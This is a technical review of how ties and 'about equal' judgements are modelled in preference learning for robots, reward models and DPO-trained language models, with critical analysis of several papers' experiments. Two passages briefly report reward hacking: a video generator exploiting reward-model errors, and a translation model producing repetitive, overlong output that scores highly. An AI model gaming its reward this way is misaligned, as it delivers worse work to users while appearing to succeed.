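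They also counted how many ties different ways of choosing questions produced on Quadruped, with a budget of 2,000 questions. Choosing pairs about which the reward model was uncertain led to more ties than choosing at random, but also to better final performance. One of these selection rules picks pairs for which a single reward model predicts a preference probability close to 50%, much as volume removal does. People would probably struggle to answer many such questions, but the simulated teacher never does because it reads the rewards directly.

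### Multi-Type Preference Learning

Ties can make up most of the Equal teacher's answers, so *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives them a separate training loss. The method, MTPL, uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty for pairs with a winner and d² for tied pairs. It averages the penalties separately for each kind of pair, then adds the averages with a weight of 1 on the wins and usually 0.05 on the ties, so a large number of ties cannot outweigh a few clear preferences.

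The teacher applies the threshold when judging two clips equal, and the learner has no threshold of its own. MTPL trains the learner to give tied clips exactly equal rewards, as a 0.5 label does. The main difference is that MTPL penalizes a large gap between tied clips much more heavily. As the difference in predicted reward, d, grows, the gradient from a 0.5 label levels off at one half, while the gradient from MTPL's d² term keeps increasing.

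Liu and colleagues added MTPL to four existing methods and tested each combination on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs each. They used the Equal teacher with the 10% setting and between 200 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows their results averaged over the four methods. The last column shows results for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Without MTPL | With MTPL | True reward |
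|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Point_mass_easy) | 1 | 494 | 897 |
| 2 | 540 | 911 | 900 |
| 3 (Hopper_hop) | 9 | 25 | 254 |
| 4 | 651 | 780 | 982 |
| 5 | 68 | 87 | 958 |
| 6 | 672 | 767 | 971 |
| 7 | 499 | 652 | 953 |
| 8 | 596 | 653 | 248 |
| 9 | 510 | 596 | 936 |
| 10 | 915 | 943 | 969 |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.34% on eight tasks. They leave out Point_mass_easy and Hopper_hop, where the improvements were 40,490% and 3,188%. Those two percentages are so large mainly because the baselines scored close to zero.

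The gain on Point_mass_easy is still important, with three of the four methods going from almost nothing to an average above 400. The agent has to guide a ball to a target, and most clips show it failing. The teacher picked a winner in fewer than 20 of its 400 answers. From the ties, the network learns that one failure is worth about as much as another, so the rare successes stand out.

The results on Hopper_hop are much less impressive. With MTPL, one method averaged 20.33 with a standard deviation of 40.46. Five runs would give almost exactly these figures if one earned about 100 and the other four earned nearly nothing. Two other methods show the same pattern. MTPL seems to have made success possible in an occasional run without solving the task.

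On the remaining tasks, many improvements are small compared with the variation between runs. On task 9, for example, one method's average rose from 454 to 559, but the standard deviations were about 250, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, MTPL had the higher average in all 40 combinations of method and task, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that. Tuning might explain some of this consistency, because six of the 40 combinations used a different weight for ties, and the baselines had no such weight to adjust.

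What caused the improvement is less clear. Liu and colleagues describe earlier methods as largely ignoring ties, but they don't state whether the runs without MTPL dropped the tied pairs or labelled them 0.5. If those runs dropped the ties, almost any use of them might have helped on Point_mass_easy, and the results don't show that d² is better than the older label. The same doubt applies to their finding that MTPL helped more on tasks with more ties, because a method that discards ties has fewer labels to learn from on those tasks.

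Liu and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward, and the average correlation fell in only seven of the 40 combinations. Training on ties alone helped somewhat, but less than training on clear preferences, and using both worked best. Raising the weight on ties to 1 slightly reduced performance.

### What a simulated tie can prove

In Bıyık and colleagues' main simulations, the users draw their answers from the same formula, with the same ε, that the robot uses to interpret them. The experiments can therefore show that the algorithm can use "About Equal" answers to learn faster, but not that people's ties follow the formula. A harder version of the test hides the value of ε from the robot but keeps the formula the same. Users whose threshold changed with fatigue, or who answered "About Equal" when confused, would test the assumption that answers follow the formula.

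MTPL assumes no particular threshold, so its simulations are less circular. But the Equal teacher's answers are still ideal, because it calls a tie only when the true rewards are close, and any clip it prefers is the better one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of their simulated flaws may not match real behaviour on its own, and suggest combining several. A method that failed with such a cooperative teacher would probably fail with people too, but success with this teacher doesn't show that a method would work with people.

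People may not judge by the reward that the simulation uses. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a robot can score well while looking clumsy. A threshold on the programmed reward would mark the wrong pairs as ties for these volunteers.

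That study also discouraged ties. Volunteers could press the space bar for "equal" but were told to avoid it and to check the displayed totals when unsure. Some pairs that would have been ties probably became wins for the clip with the higher programmed reward, so the human labels depend slightly on the same reward the simulated teacher uses. *PAWS* (2026) removes the option. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two robot-arm tasks (500 comparisons per task) and had to choose a winner every time.

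The evidence for offering "about equal" as an answer in robotics is much weaker from human studies than from simulations. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a key for marking ties but did not measure what the ties contributed. A direct test would randomly assign people to an interface with or without the option, ask everyone the same number of questions and have them judge the resulting robot behaviour.

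AI models now do some of the labelling. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare scenes of a simulated robot arm. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a model compares two videos of a robot attempting the same task and answers A, B or tie. Its instructions reserve ties for videos that "genuinely show the same level of task completion", because the researchers want most labels to identify the better video. Such wording affects how often the model answers "tie", so it helps set the threshold even though nobody chooses a value for ε.

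## Reward models trained on forced choices between equal answers

In one conversation from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The judge had to name a winner and picked the first. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the collection, and the average difference between the two answers' rewards was 0.003.

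Liu, Ge and Zhu use this pair to argue that people often see such answers as ties. If judges guess when they see a tie, a Bradley–Terry model learns reward differences that are too small.

### How guessing shrinks the rewards

Suppose judges follow the Rao–Kupper model but must name a winner, and toss a coin when they perceive a tie. As before,

P(A chosen) = ½σ(d − ε) + ½σ(d + ε).

A Bradley–Terry model explains the same choices with a single difference, d̂, for which σ(d̂) equals this probability. That makes d̂ the logarithm of the odds that judges choose A over B. In both probabilities, the two logistic terms add up to a fraction with the same denominator, which cancels in the odds and leaves

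d̂ = log[(e^d + c)/(e^(−d) + c)], where c = (ν² + 1)/(2ν) and ν = e^ε.

Without a threshold, c is 1 and d̂ equals d. Adding a threshold makes c greater than 1. If A is the better answer, d̂ is smaller than d whenever e^d + c < 1 + c·e^d, which rearranges to (c − 1)(e^d − 1) > 0. Both factors are positive, so the learned difference is always too small. It stays positive because e^d is larger than e^(−d), so the better answer still ranks higher.

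Liu, Ge and Zhu, who write θ for ν, use ν = 5 in their main tests. At that value, equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time and c is 2.6.

| True difference | Learned difference | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 65% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 72% |
| 5 | 4.06 | 81% |

With c = 2.6, very small differences shrink to 2/(1 + c), or 56%, of their size. For large differences, the error approaches but never exceeds log c, about 0.96. With ν = 2, very small differences shrink to 89% of their size and the error stays below 0.22. With ν = 10, they shrink to 33% and the error stays below 1.62.

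The formula is exact for a pair that judges compare in isolation. With three answers, the learned difference between the lowest and highest must equal the sum of the two steps between them. The values in the table don't meet this condition, because two steps of 0.58 make 1.17, not 1.30. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and judges compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fits steps of 0.62 and still ranks the answers correctly.

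These results assume that judges forced to choose between tied answers guess at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie has usually perceived some difference, but one smaller than ε. If judges followed that faint impression when forced to choose, the Bradley–Terry model would be exactly right and need no correction. Liu, Ge and Zhu don't test the assumption of random guessing on people. Real judges probably guess at random on some pairs and follow a faint impression on others, in which case the table overstates the shrinkage for a given threshold.

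### When the size of a difference matters

Small reward differences shrink more than large ones, which is a problem for uses that depend on the size of the differences. Shrinking every difference by the same proportion would do little harm, since the scale of the rewards is partly a convention. The order of the answers stays the same, so a developer who uses the rewards only to pick the better of two answers is unaffected.

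Averaging learned rewards over prompts can therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose a change to a language model raises the true reward of its answer to one prompt by 5 and lowers the reward of its answers to six others by 1 each. The total true reward falls by 1. The learned differences are 4.06 for the gain and 3.50 for the six losses combined, so the total learned reward rises by 0.56.

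Combining objectives is risky for a similar reason. An answer that is better than its rival by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 0.8 on harmlessness should win by 0.2 when the two objectives have equal weights. But if helpfulness judges guess on ties with ν = 5 and harmlessness judges have no threshold, the learned differences are 0.58 and 0.8, so the other answer wins.

Reinforcement learning weighs reward against distance from the starting model, using the factor β. With β = 0.1, a true reward difference of d = 0.1 should multiply the odds between two answers by e^(d/β), or 2.7, but the learned difference of 0.056 multiplies them by only 1.7. Lowering β to 0.056 would correct this pair, but a true difference of 5 would then have the effect of 7.3, so no single β corrects every pair.

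### The correction and its tests

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose undoing the shrinkage during training. At each step, their algorithm treats the model's current difference for a pair as the shrunken value d̂ and solves the equation for the true difference that would have produced it. It then uses that larger difference in the Bradley–Terry penalty. With ν = 5, a current difference of 0.58 enters the penalty as 1.

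As printed, the algorithm makes the shrinkage worse because it enlarges the model's difference before putting it into the penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the number inside it equals the log-odds in the labels, which are 0.58 for a true difference of 1. Training therefore settles where the enlarged difference is 0.58 and the model's own difference is only 0.33. To settle at 1, the algorithm would have to shrink the model's difference instead. That amounts to using −log[½σ(d − ε) + ½σ(d + ε)], which doesn't require solving an equation.

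The experiments may have used the correct version of the algorithm. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe their method as a variant of DPO with an offset, in which the preferred answer must lead by more than a set amount. That description fits a penalty that reduces the preferred answer's lead, but the printed algorithm increases the lead.

They first applied the correction to DPO, training a 160-million-parameter language model on HH-RLHF for one epoch. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the human-preferred answer the higher reward.

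| ν | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

The gain is puzzling, because accuracy depends only on how the answers are ranked, and the bias doesn't change the ranking. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the correction should not affect accuracy. It may instead have changed how a small model learns in a single pass over the data, for example by changing how much each pair affects the model's updates.

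The improvement may also be partly due to chance. The reported accuracies match, to four decimal places, 128, 134, 145 and 143 correct answers out of 240, so the test probably used 240 pairs. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between any two is about 4.5 points, so a gain of 7 points is weak evidence. Comparing the methods pair by pair might strengthen it.

Liu, Ge and Zhu then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using only ν = 5. Two open language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, compared its answers with those of ordinary DPO. The corrected model won 55.8% of the comparisons judged by Llama and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen. These figures exclude ties and cases where the judge refused to answer. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons, so it is hard to tell how reliable the results are.

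In a separate simulation, they generated a random true reward and compared a model that learned from tie labels with a Bradley–Terry model that learned from guesses. The model that learned from tie labels had a smaller average error in its reward differences, by 0.021 at ν = 2, 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10. The theory predicts an improvement, but without the scale of the simulated rewards we can't tell whether this one is large.

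The threshold has little support. Liu, Ge and Zhu picked ν = 5 because it gave the best accuracy of the few values they tried. They had no human tie labels to estimate it from, so they used Llama and Qwen to label whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%).

A threshold of ν = 5 would predict many more ties. In the ten reward models from Wang and colleagues, 83.6% of pairs have an average difference between −0.6 and 2.94. If guessing on ties had shrunk these differences at ν = 5, the true differences would lie between about −1.0 and 3.9. Even the most unequal of these pairs would tie 9% of the time, so at least 7% of all pairs would be ties. Either people declare ties much more readily than these language models, or a threshold of 5 is too high.

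### Tie labels from people

Developers of video generators have let human judges mark two videos as tied. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward differences. A version that accounts for ties kept those differences near zero, as it was trained to do, and kept large differences for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same kind of model and again sets the tie parameter to 5 by hand.

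*SoliReward* (2025) adds tied pairs for a different reason, warning that training only on wins and losses can lead to reward hacking, in which a video generator learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model. A reward model trained on a winner in every pair may give a very high reward to some irrelevant detail, and the generator then produces more of that detail. The bias formula doesn't cover this because it assumes unlimited data. In practice, judges usually compare a given pair only once or a few times, so a guess can leave a lasting error in the learned rewards.

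### Counting a tie as 0.5

A label of 0.5 removes the guess without adding a threshold. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this old shortcut to graded answers. Each comparison gets a label Z between 0 and 1, and adds the penalty

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d).

Z is 1 when the first answer clearly wins, 0.5 for a tie, and might be 0.75 when the first answer is "slightly better". The method uses labels that developers often throw away. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that Meta collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models, but merged the top two for training and discarded the other two.

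Liu, Pan and colleagues assume only that the average label for a pair, with a tie counted as half a win, equals the share of the whole population who prefer the first answer. If 80% prefer it, the labels could be 60% wins and 40% ties, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 70% wins, 20% ties and 10% losses. Labels of 80% wins, 10% ties and 10% losses would violate the assumption, because they average 0.85. For grades such as "slightly better", they suggest telling judges that the label means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This gives the number a clear meaning, but judges must then estimate other people's opinions as well as form their own.

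Labeling ties as 0.5 leaves the same bias as forced choices. With a true difference of 1 and ν = 5, Rao–Kupper judges name the better answer 35% of the time, name the worse answer 7% of the time, and call a tie 58% of the time. The average label is 0.64, which is also the share of judges who would choose the better answer if they settled every tie with a coin toss. A Bradley–Terry model therefore learns a difference of 0.58 from either kind of data. Dropping the ties would give 1.64.

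Whether 0.58 is a mistake depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. Liu, Ge and Zhu want it to measure the difference that judges perceive, which is 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues want it to reproduce the population's choices, which 0.58 does exactly if people guess on ties. If people instead follow faint impressions when forced to choose, 73% would choose the better answer, so the average label of 0.64 would violate the assumption that it matches the population's choices.

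Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that any two sets of grades that satisfy their assumption have the same expected penalty. Finer labels would therefore lead to the same rewards as coarser ones with unlimited data, but they help when data is limited because they are less random. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, a win-or-lose label has a variance of 0.16. Counting a tie as half a win, a mixture of 60% wins and 40% ties has the same average but a variance of 0.06.

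They make this precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. It appears in upper limits on the gap between training and test error. They prove that this complexity is never higher with their graded labels than with win-or-lose ones. However, a smaller upper limit on the gap doesn't guarantee a smaller error for any particular model.

### What graded labels did in experiments

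Liu, Pan and colleagues also had no graded labels from people, so they used a large reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each answer in a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. They drew labels with two, three or five levels from those probabilities, and trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on each set of labels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

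| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On the held-out pairs, the differences are within the normal variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding ties to win-or-lose labels raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, and using five levels added at most one more point.

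These labels were unusually favourable to ties because Liu, Pan and colleagues drew them to satisfy the assumption exactly. With three levels, the simulated judge either names the answer the large model prefers or calls a tie. A pair with a preference probability of 80% gets the wrong winner a fifth of the time under win-or-lose labels, but never under three-level labels. Human judges who can call a tie still make mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

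A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Compared with no ties, shares of 25%, 50% and 75% raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but RewardBench scores showed no consistent pattern. Models trained only on ties learned to give every answer the same reward.

Training with ties had a much clearer effect on the predicted strength of preferences than on the ranking. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured each model's average penalty, using the large model's probabilities as the correct labels. A model that called every pair 50–50 would score 0.69. Without ties in training, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, so both were badly overconfident even though they usually ranked the answers correctly. With 25% ties, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.60. This supports using ties wherever the size of a reward difference matters, even if they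 barely improve the ranking.

### Learning the thresholds from graded answers

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the Rao–Kupper model needs a hand-tuned threshold, and that five grades would need several. The method in *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the thresholds from the data. It divides reward differences into seven intervals, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with "about equal" in the middle. In its symmetric version, the middle interval runs from −ε to ε, as in the Rao–Kupper model.

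The experiments used two datasets of graded human judgments, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with three language models and two benchmarks. The symmetric version had a higher average score than soft labels, which give each grade a hand-set probability, in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its average lead was about 4 points. The symmetric version was the best of all six methods in seven of the 12 comparisons, so its advantage over other ways of using the grades is less consistent. Every experiment used a single random seed.

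Learning the thresholds alongside the rewards seems to work better than adding them afterwards. On new HelpSteer2 pairs, the joint model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% when thresholds were added to a finished reward model. The learned thresholds also worked well with miscalibrated judges. When the researchers moved every label by one grade, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels.

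The joint model also made smaller mistakes. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, scoring the worse answer 3.83 higher on average. The joint model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Part of the drop in the average gap may reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps rewards small. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, so it is the safer comparison.

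### Grading each answer separately

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model grades each answer separately by assigning a probability to every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If each answer has a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, A's rating is higher 25% of the time and the ratings are equal 50% of the time. The method has no tie label, and every recorded pair has a winner, so training lowers the probability of equal ratings.

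An optional label marks each answer as good, normal or bad, and training moves the model's ratings of that answer towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. One of two good answers must still be chosen as the winner, but their average ratings should end up within about two points of each other, which limits how far the forced choice can push them apart.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the extra labels barely changed average accuracy on four benchmarks, which was 73.9% with them and 74.2% without. On RewardBench, they cut the calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Most of the quality labels came from an AI model with simple manual corrections, so they are not independent human judgements.

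The researchers also tried scoring each answer by its most likely rating instead of the average over all nine. This produced many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. The small differences between average ratings evidently helped to identify the better answer, so there is good reason to keep them when scoring answers, even if the training data include ties.

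## Language models fine-tuned on tied answers

DPO has no separate reward model, so when a judge's guess is recorded as a win, training on it directly changes the language model's probabilities. Developers mostly avoid this by training only on pairs with a clear winner. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the DPO stage, Meta kept pairs in which judges had marked one answer "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar answers. Qwen2's developers sampled several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Chen and colleagues, who cite both examples, confirm that plain DPO works best on such pairs. They also show that a language model can learn from ties if the training loss includes a term for them.

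### Developers still filter out close pairs

Recent training recipes also favor pairs of answers whose scores differ. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes building DPO data by having a judge model score four answers to each prompt, then pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) removes pairs with identical scores. For safety training, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum gap between the two answers' risk scores and requires the preferred answer itself to be safe enough.

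*DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from documents, is stricter in the middle of its quality range. If the better answer scores between 800 and 900, the other must score at least 400 points less. The stated reason is that a small reward difference makes the updates for the preferred and rejected answers too similar, so they interfere with each other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives another reason to filter. In most task categories of the open DPO datasets it examines, an independent reward model disagrees with the recorded winner in a noticeable share of pairs.

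Developers set the threshold by hand for each filter that requires a minimum gap between a judge's scores. The filter removes pairs with smaller gaps before training, so the language model gets no information from the data that two answers are about equally good. Rao and Kupper objected in 1967 that a statistical model that doesn't allow ties discards some of the information judges give when they state no preference.

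### One penalty for wins and another for ties

In DPO, a reward difference of d between two answers means that training has multiplied the odds between them by e^(d/β). Chen and colleagues point out that this relation does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. One can therefore use d in a different model of choice.

With Rao–Kupper, each recorded win adds the penalty

−log σ(d − ε),

and each recorded tie adds

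−log σ(d − ε) − log σ(−d − ε) − log(ν² − 1), where ν = e^ε.

The last term is constant when the threshold is fixed, so it has no effect on training. The gradients of the first two terms with respect to d have opposite signs and cancel when d is zero.

With Davidson, the two penalties are

log(1 + e^(−d) + 2κe^(−d/2)) for a win, and

log(1 + e^(−d) + 2κe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log 2κ for a tie.

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 (so ε is 1.10) and κ to 1. At κ = 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry judges who each perceive half the reward difference. An answer wins if both judges choose it, and the pair ties if they disagree.

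The gradient shows what each penalty does to d. A positive number in this table means that training pushes d up, and a negative number means that it pulls d down:

| Reward difference d | Plain DPO, win | Rao–Kupper, win | Davidson, win | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

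For a tie under Rao–Kupper, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference d is σ(ε − d) − σ(ε + d), where ε is the indifference threshold. It is zero when the rewards are equal, negative when the first answer has the higher reward and positive when it has the lower, so it always moves d towards zero. Plain DPO has no term that does this.

Training on a tie pulls the two rewards together even when their difference, d, is already within the threshold. At d = 0.5, well inside the threshold of 1.10, the Rao–Kupper penalty still pulls with a strength of 0.19. If several judges compared the same pair, the answers that named a winner would counteract this pull, and d would settle at a value that fits all the answers. In Chen and colleagues' data, each pair has a single label, so only what the model learns from other pairs can keep a tied pair's rewards apart.

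### Translation and summarisation

To build clear and tied pairs for translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair. For plain DPO, the translation with the slightly higher score in the tied pair counted as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

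For summarisation, they used a public collection of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which has no tie labels. They first trained a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters on the whole collection. For each post, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest learned reward difference as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data. To check the labels, they swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained plain DPO. The new model's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the swap, so the recorded winners of those pairs evidently carried little information.

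They trained each version with many values of β and measured its quality and how far its output probabilities had moved from where they started (the KL divergence). The table gives each version's best quality and the smallest KL divergence at which it reached that quality. For summaries, quality is the model's win rate in 256 comparisons with human-written summaries, judged by a reward model.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | Distance | Summaries, win rate | Distance |
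|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

The table omits one run, plain DPO on clear pairs with β = 0.1. It had the highest BLEURT score for Chinese, 67.7, but its translations were very repetitive and three times as long as they should have been. Its distance from the starting model was 174. Chen and colleagues treat such a large distance as a sign that the model has learned to exploit the measure.

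On Chinese–English translation, adding tied pairs to plain DPO takes half a point off a total BLEURT gain of 5.5. This loss is small but appears over most of the range of β. With either of the new penalties, the loss disappears and the model ends up less than half as far from its starting point as a model trained with plain DPO on clear pairs.

The best win rates for summaries are too close to rank the versions, since each has a standard error of about three percentage points. The difference is clearer among models that stayed close to the starting model. Rao–Kupper and Davidson both won about 68% of comparisons at a distance of about 12. Plain DPO won 64% at a distance of 10 when trained on clear pairs, and 57% at a distance of 17 when trained with ties.

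The French–English results support the new versions much less. Chen and colleagues report the same advantage there, but the best BLEURT scores of all four versions lie between 76.4 and 76.6, so adding ties to plain DPO did almost no harm. At β = 1.2, plain DPO with ties scored 76.4 at a distance of 8.5 from the untrained model, closer than Rao–Kupper at any setting. Rao–Kupper's translations also grew longer as β rose, and at β = 1.2 they were 57% longer than the human ones. On COMET, another automatic measure, they scored lower than the untrained model's translations (84.8 against 85.4). With so few training pairs, this may be an accident of one run, but it is a reason not to rely on BLEURT alone.

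### Why ties keep a model close to its start

Chen and colleagues explain the shorter distances with a formula for the ideal result of DPO. If a share γ of judges prefers the first answer, training should multiply the odds between the two answers by

(γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β).

When γ is 75% and β is 0.1, the factor is about 59,000. When γ is 50%, as in a tie, the factor is 1, so the odds between the two answers should stay exactly as they were in the starting model. Both answers could still become more or less likely relative to everything else the model might write. Because it fixes these odds, training on ties can also teach a model to ignore an irrelevant difference between two tied answers, which is the idea behind *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*.

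The formula also explains why ties kept even plain DPO closer to its starting point in most runs. If the recorded winner of a tied pair is close to random, the pushes cancel out on average only when d is zero. At d = 1, plain DPO pushes up by 0.27 if the label favours the first answer and pulls down by 0.73 if it favours the second, an average pull of 0.23 towards zero. But each pair has only one label, so the model also learns from the random choice of winner, which a tie label removes.

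Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would also avoid choosing winners arbitrarily, without a threshold. The translation and summarisation experiments show that a loss designed for ties works better than choosing winners arbitrarily. They did not test half-wins, so they do not show that the loss needs an indifference threshold.

For the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added experiments, using other definitions of a tie, in which the new losses did better than plain DPO on translation and mathematical reasoning. According to their slides, two translations tie if different automatic measures rank them in opposite orders. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each problem and, if all eight were correct, labelled a random pair as a tie. They attribute the gain in maths to the model keeping more of the answers it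 already got right. That fits the formula, because a tie between two correct solutions discourages the model from dropping either in favour of the other. The translation ties are harder to interpret, since each translation may be much better than the other in some respect.

### Telling ties from clear pairs

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties in new data. They built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from other Chinese–English sentences and predicted whichever of the three outcomes the Rao–Kupper formula made most probable. At ν = 3, this means predicting a tie whenever the two rewards are within 0.85 of each other. Calling every pair a tie would be right 50% of the time. With β = 0.1, the results were:

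| Training | All pairs correct | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Standard deviation of d on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

About half of the 13-point gain came from adding ties to the data, and the rest from the new loss. Recognising ties made the Rao–Kupper model worse at identifying clear pairs, of which it found 12.6 points fewer than plain DPO did.

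The last column shows most directly how plain DPO treats equal answers. The average reward difference on tied pairs was only 0.7, so the model did not favour one side overall, but it had learned strong preferences within individual pairs, in both directions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 13.2 means odds of about half a million to one, here for translations with nearly identical scores.

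Rao–Kupper shrank reward differences on both clear and tied pairs, but proportionally more on tied pairs. With plain DPO, the typical difference (the root mean square) was 14.5 on clear pairs, only slightly larger than the 13.2 on tied pairs. With Rao–Kupper, it was 5.2 on clear pairs, four times the 1.3 on tied pairs.

The baseline here is the β = 0.1 model whose translations were three times too long, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. At β = 0.5, where both versions translated well, overall accuracy still rose from 52.8% to 64.2%, and the standard deviation on tied pairs fell from 9.4 to 1.4. However, the Rao–Kupper model recognised ties better at β = 0.1 than at the values of β that gave the best translations.

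### Nobody measured the threshold

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 because they assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, so their results don't measure how large a difference people can perceive. They did not try other values, but they think tuning ν would probably improve the results.

Their data could not have supplied a meaningful estimate either. The researchers took one clear pair and one tied pair from each sentence, which fixed the share of ties at one half. They counted the two closest translations of a sentence as a tie, however far apart they were. A gap that counted as a tie for one sentence could therefore have been larger than the gap between the best and worst translations of another.

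The effect of the threshold also depends on β. To produce a reward difference of 1.10, training must multiply the odds between two answers by 3^(1/β), which is 3 when β is 1 but about 59,000 when β is 0.1. This is less extreme than it sounds for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Still, changing β while keeping ε fixed changes how far the language model must move before two answers stop counting as practically equal.

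### TODO: the same model with a smaller threshold

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), arrived at the same two Rao–Kupper penalties and tested them on general chat models. Their usual threshold is ε = 0.5, less than half of Chen and colleagues' value. At this threshold, two equal answers have a 24% chance of tying, and each has a 38% chance of winning. A tie can be the most probable outcome only if ε is above 0.69, so this model could not sort new pairs into ties and wins as Chen and colleagues' model does.

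Guo and colleagues chose the threshold to keep early training stable. At the start, when every reward difference is close to zero, they wanted a win to add a penalty of at most 1.0 and a tie at most 1.5. Only thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.54 meet both limits. This is a reasonable way to set up training, but it uses no information about judges.

The exact threshold seems to matter little if it is small. When Guo and colleagues used thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, accuracy on new pairs differed by less than one percentage point on each of four training sets. Training diverged on one of the four sets at 0.8 and on three at 1.2. Chen and colleagues had no such trouble at 1.10. The difference is probably due to β, which Guo and colleagues set to only 0.01. With β that small, a reward difference of 1.2 requires multiplying the odds between two answers by e^120.

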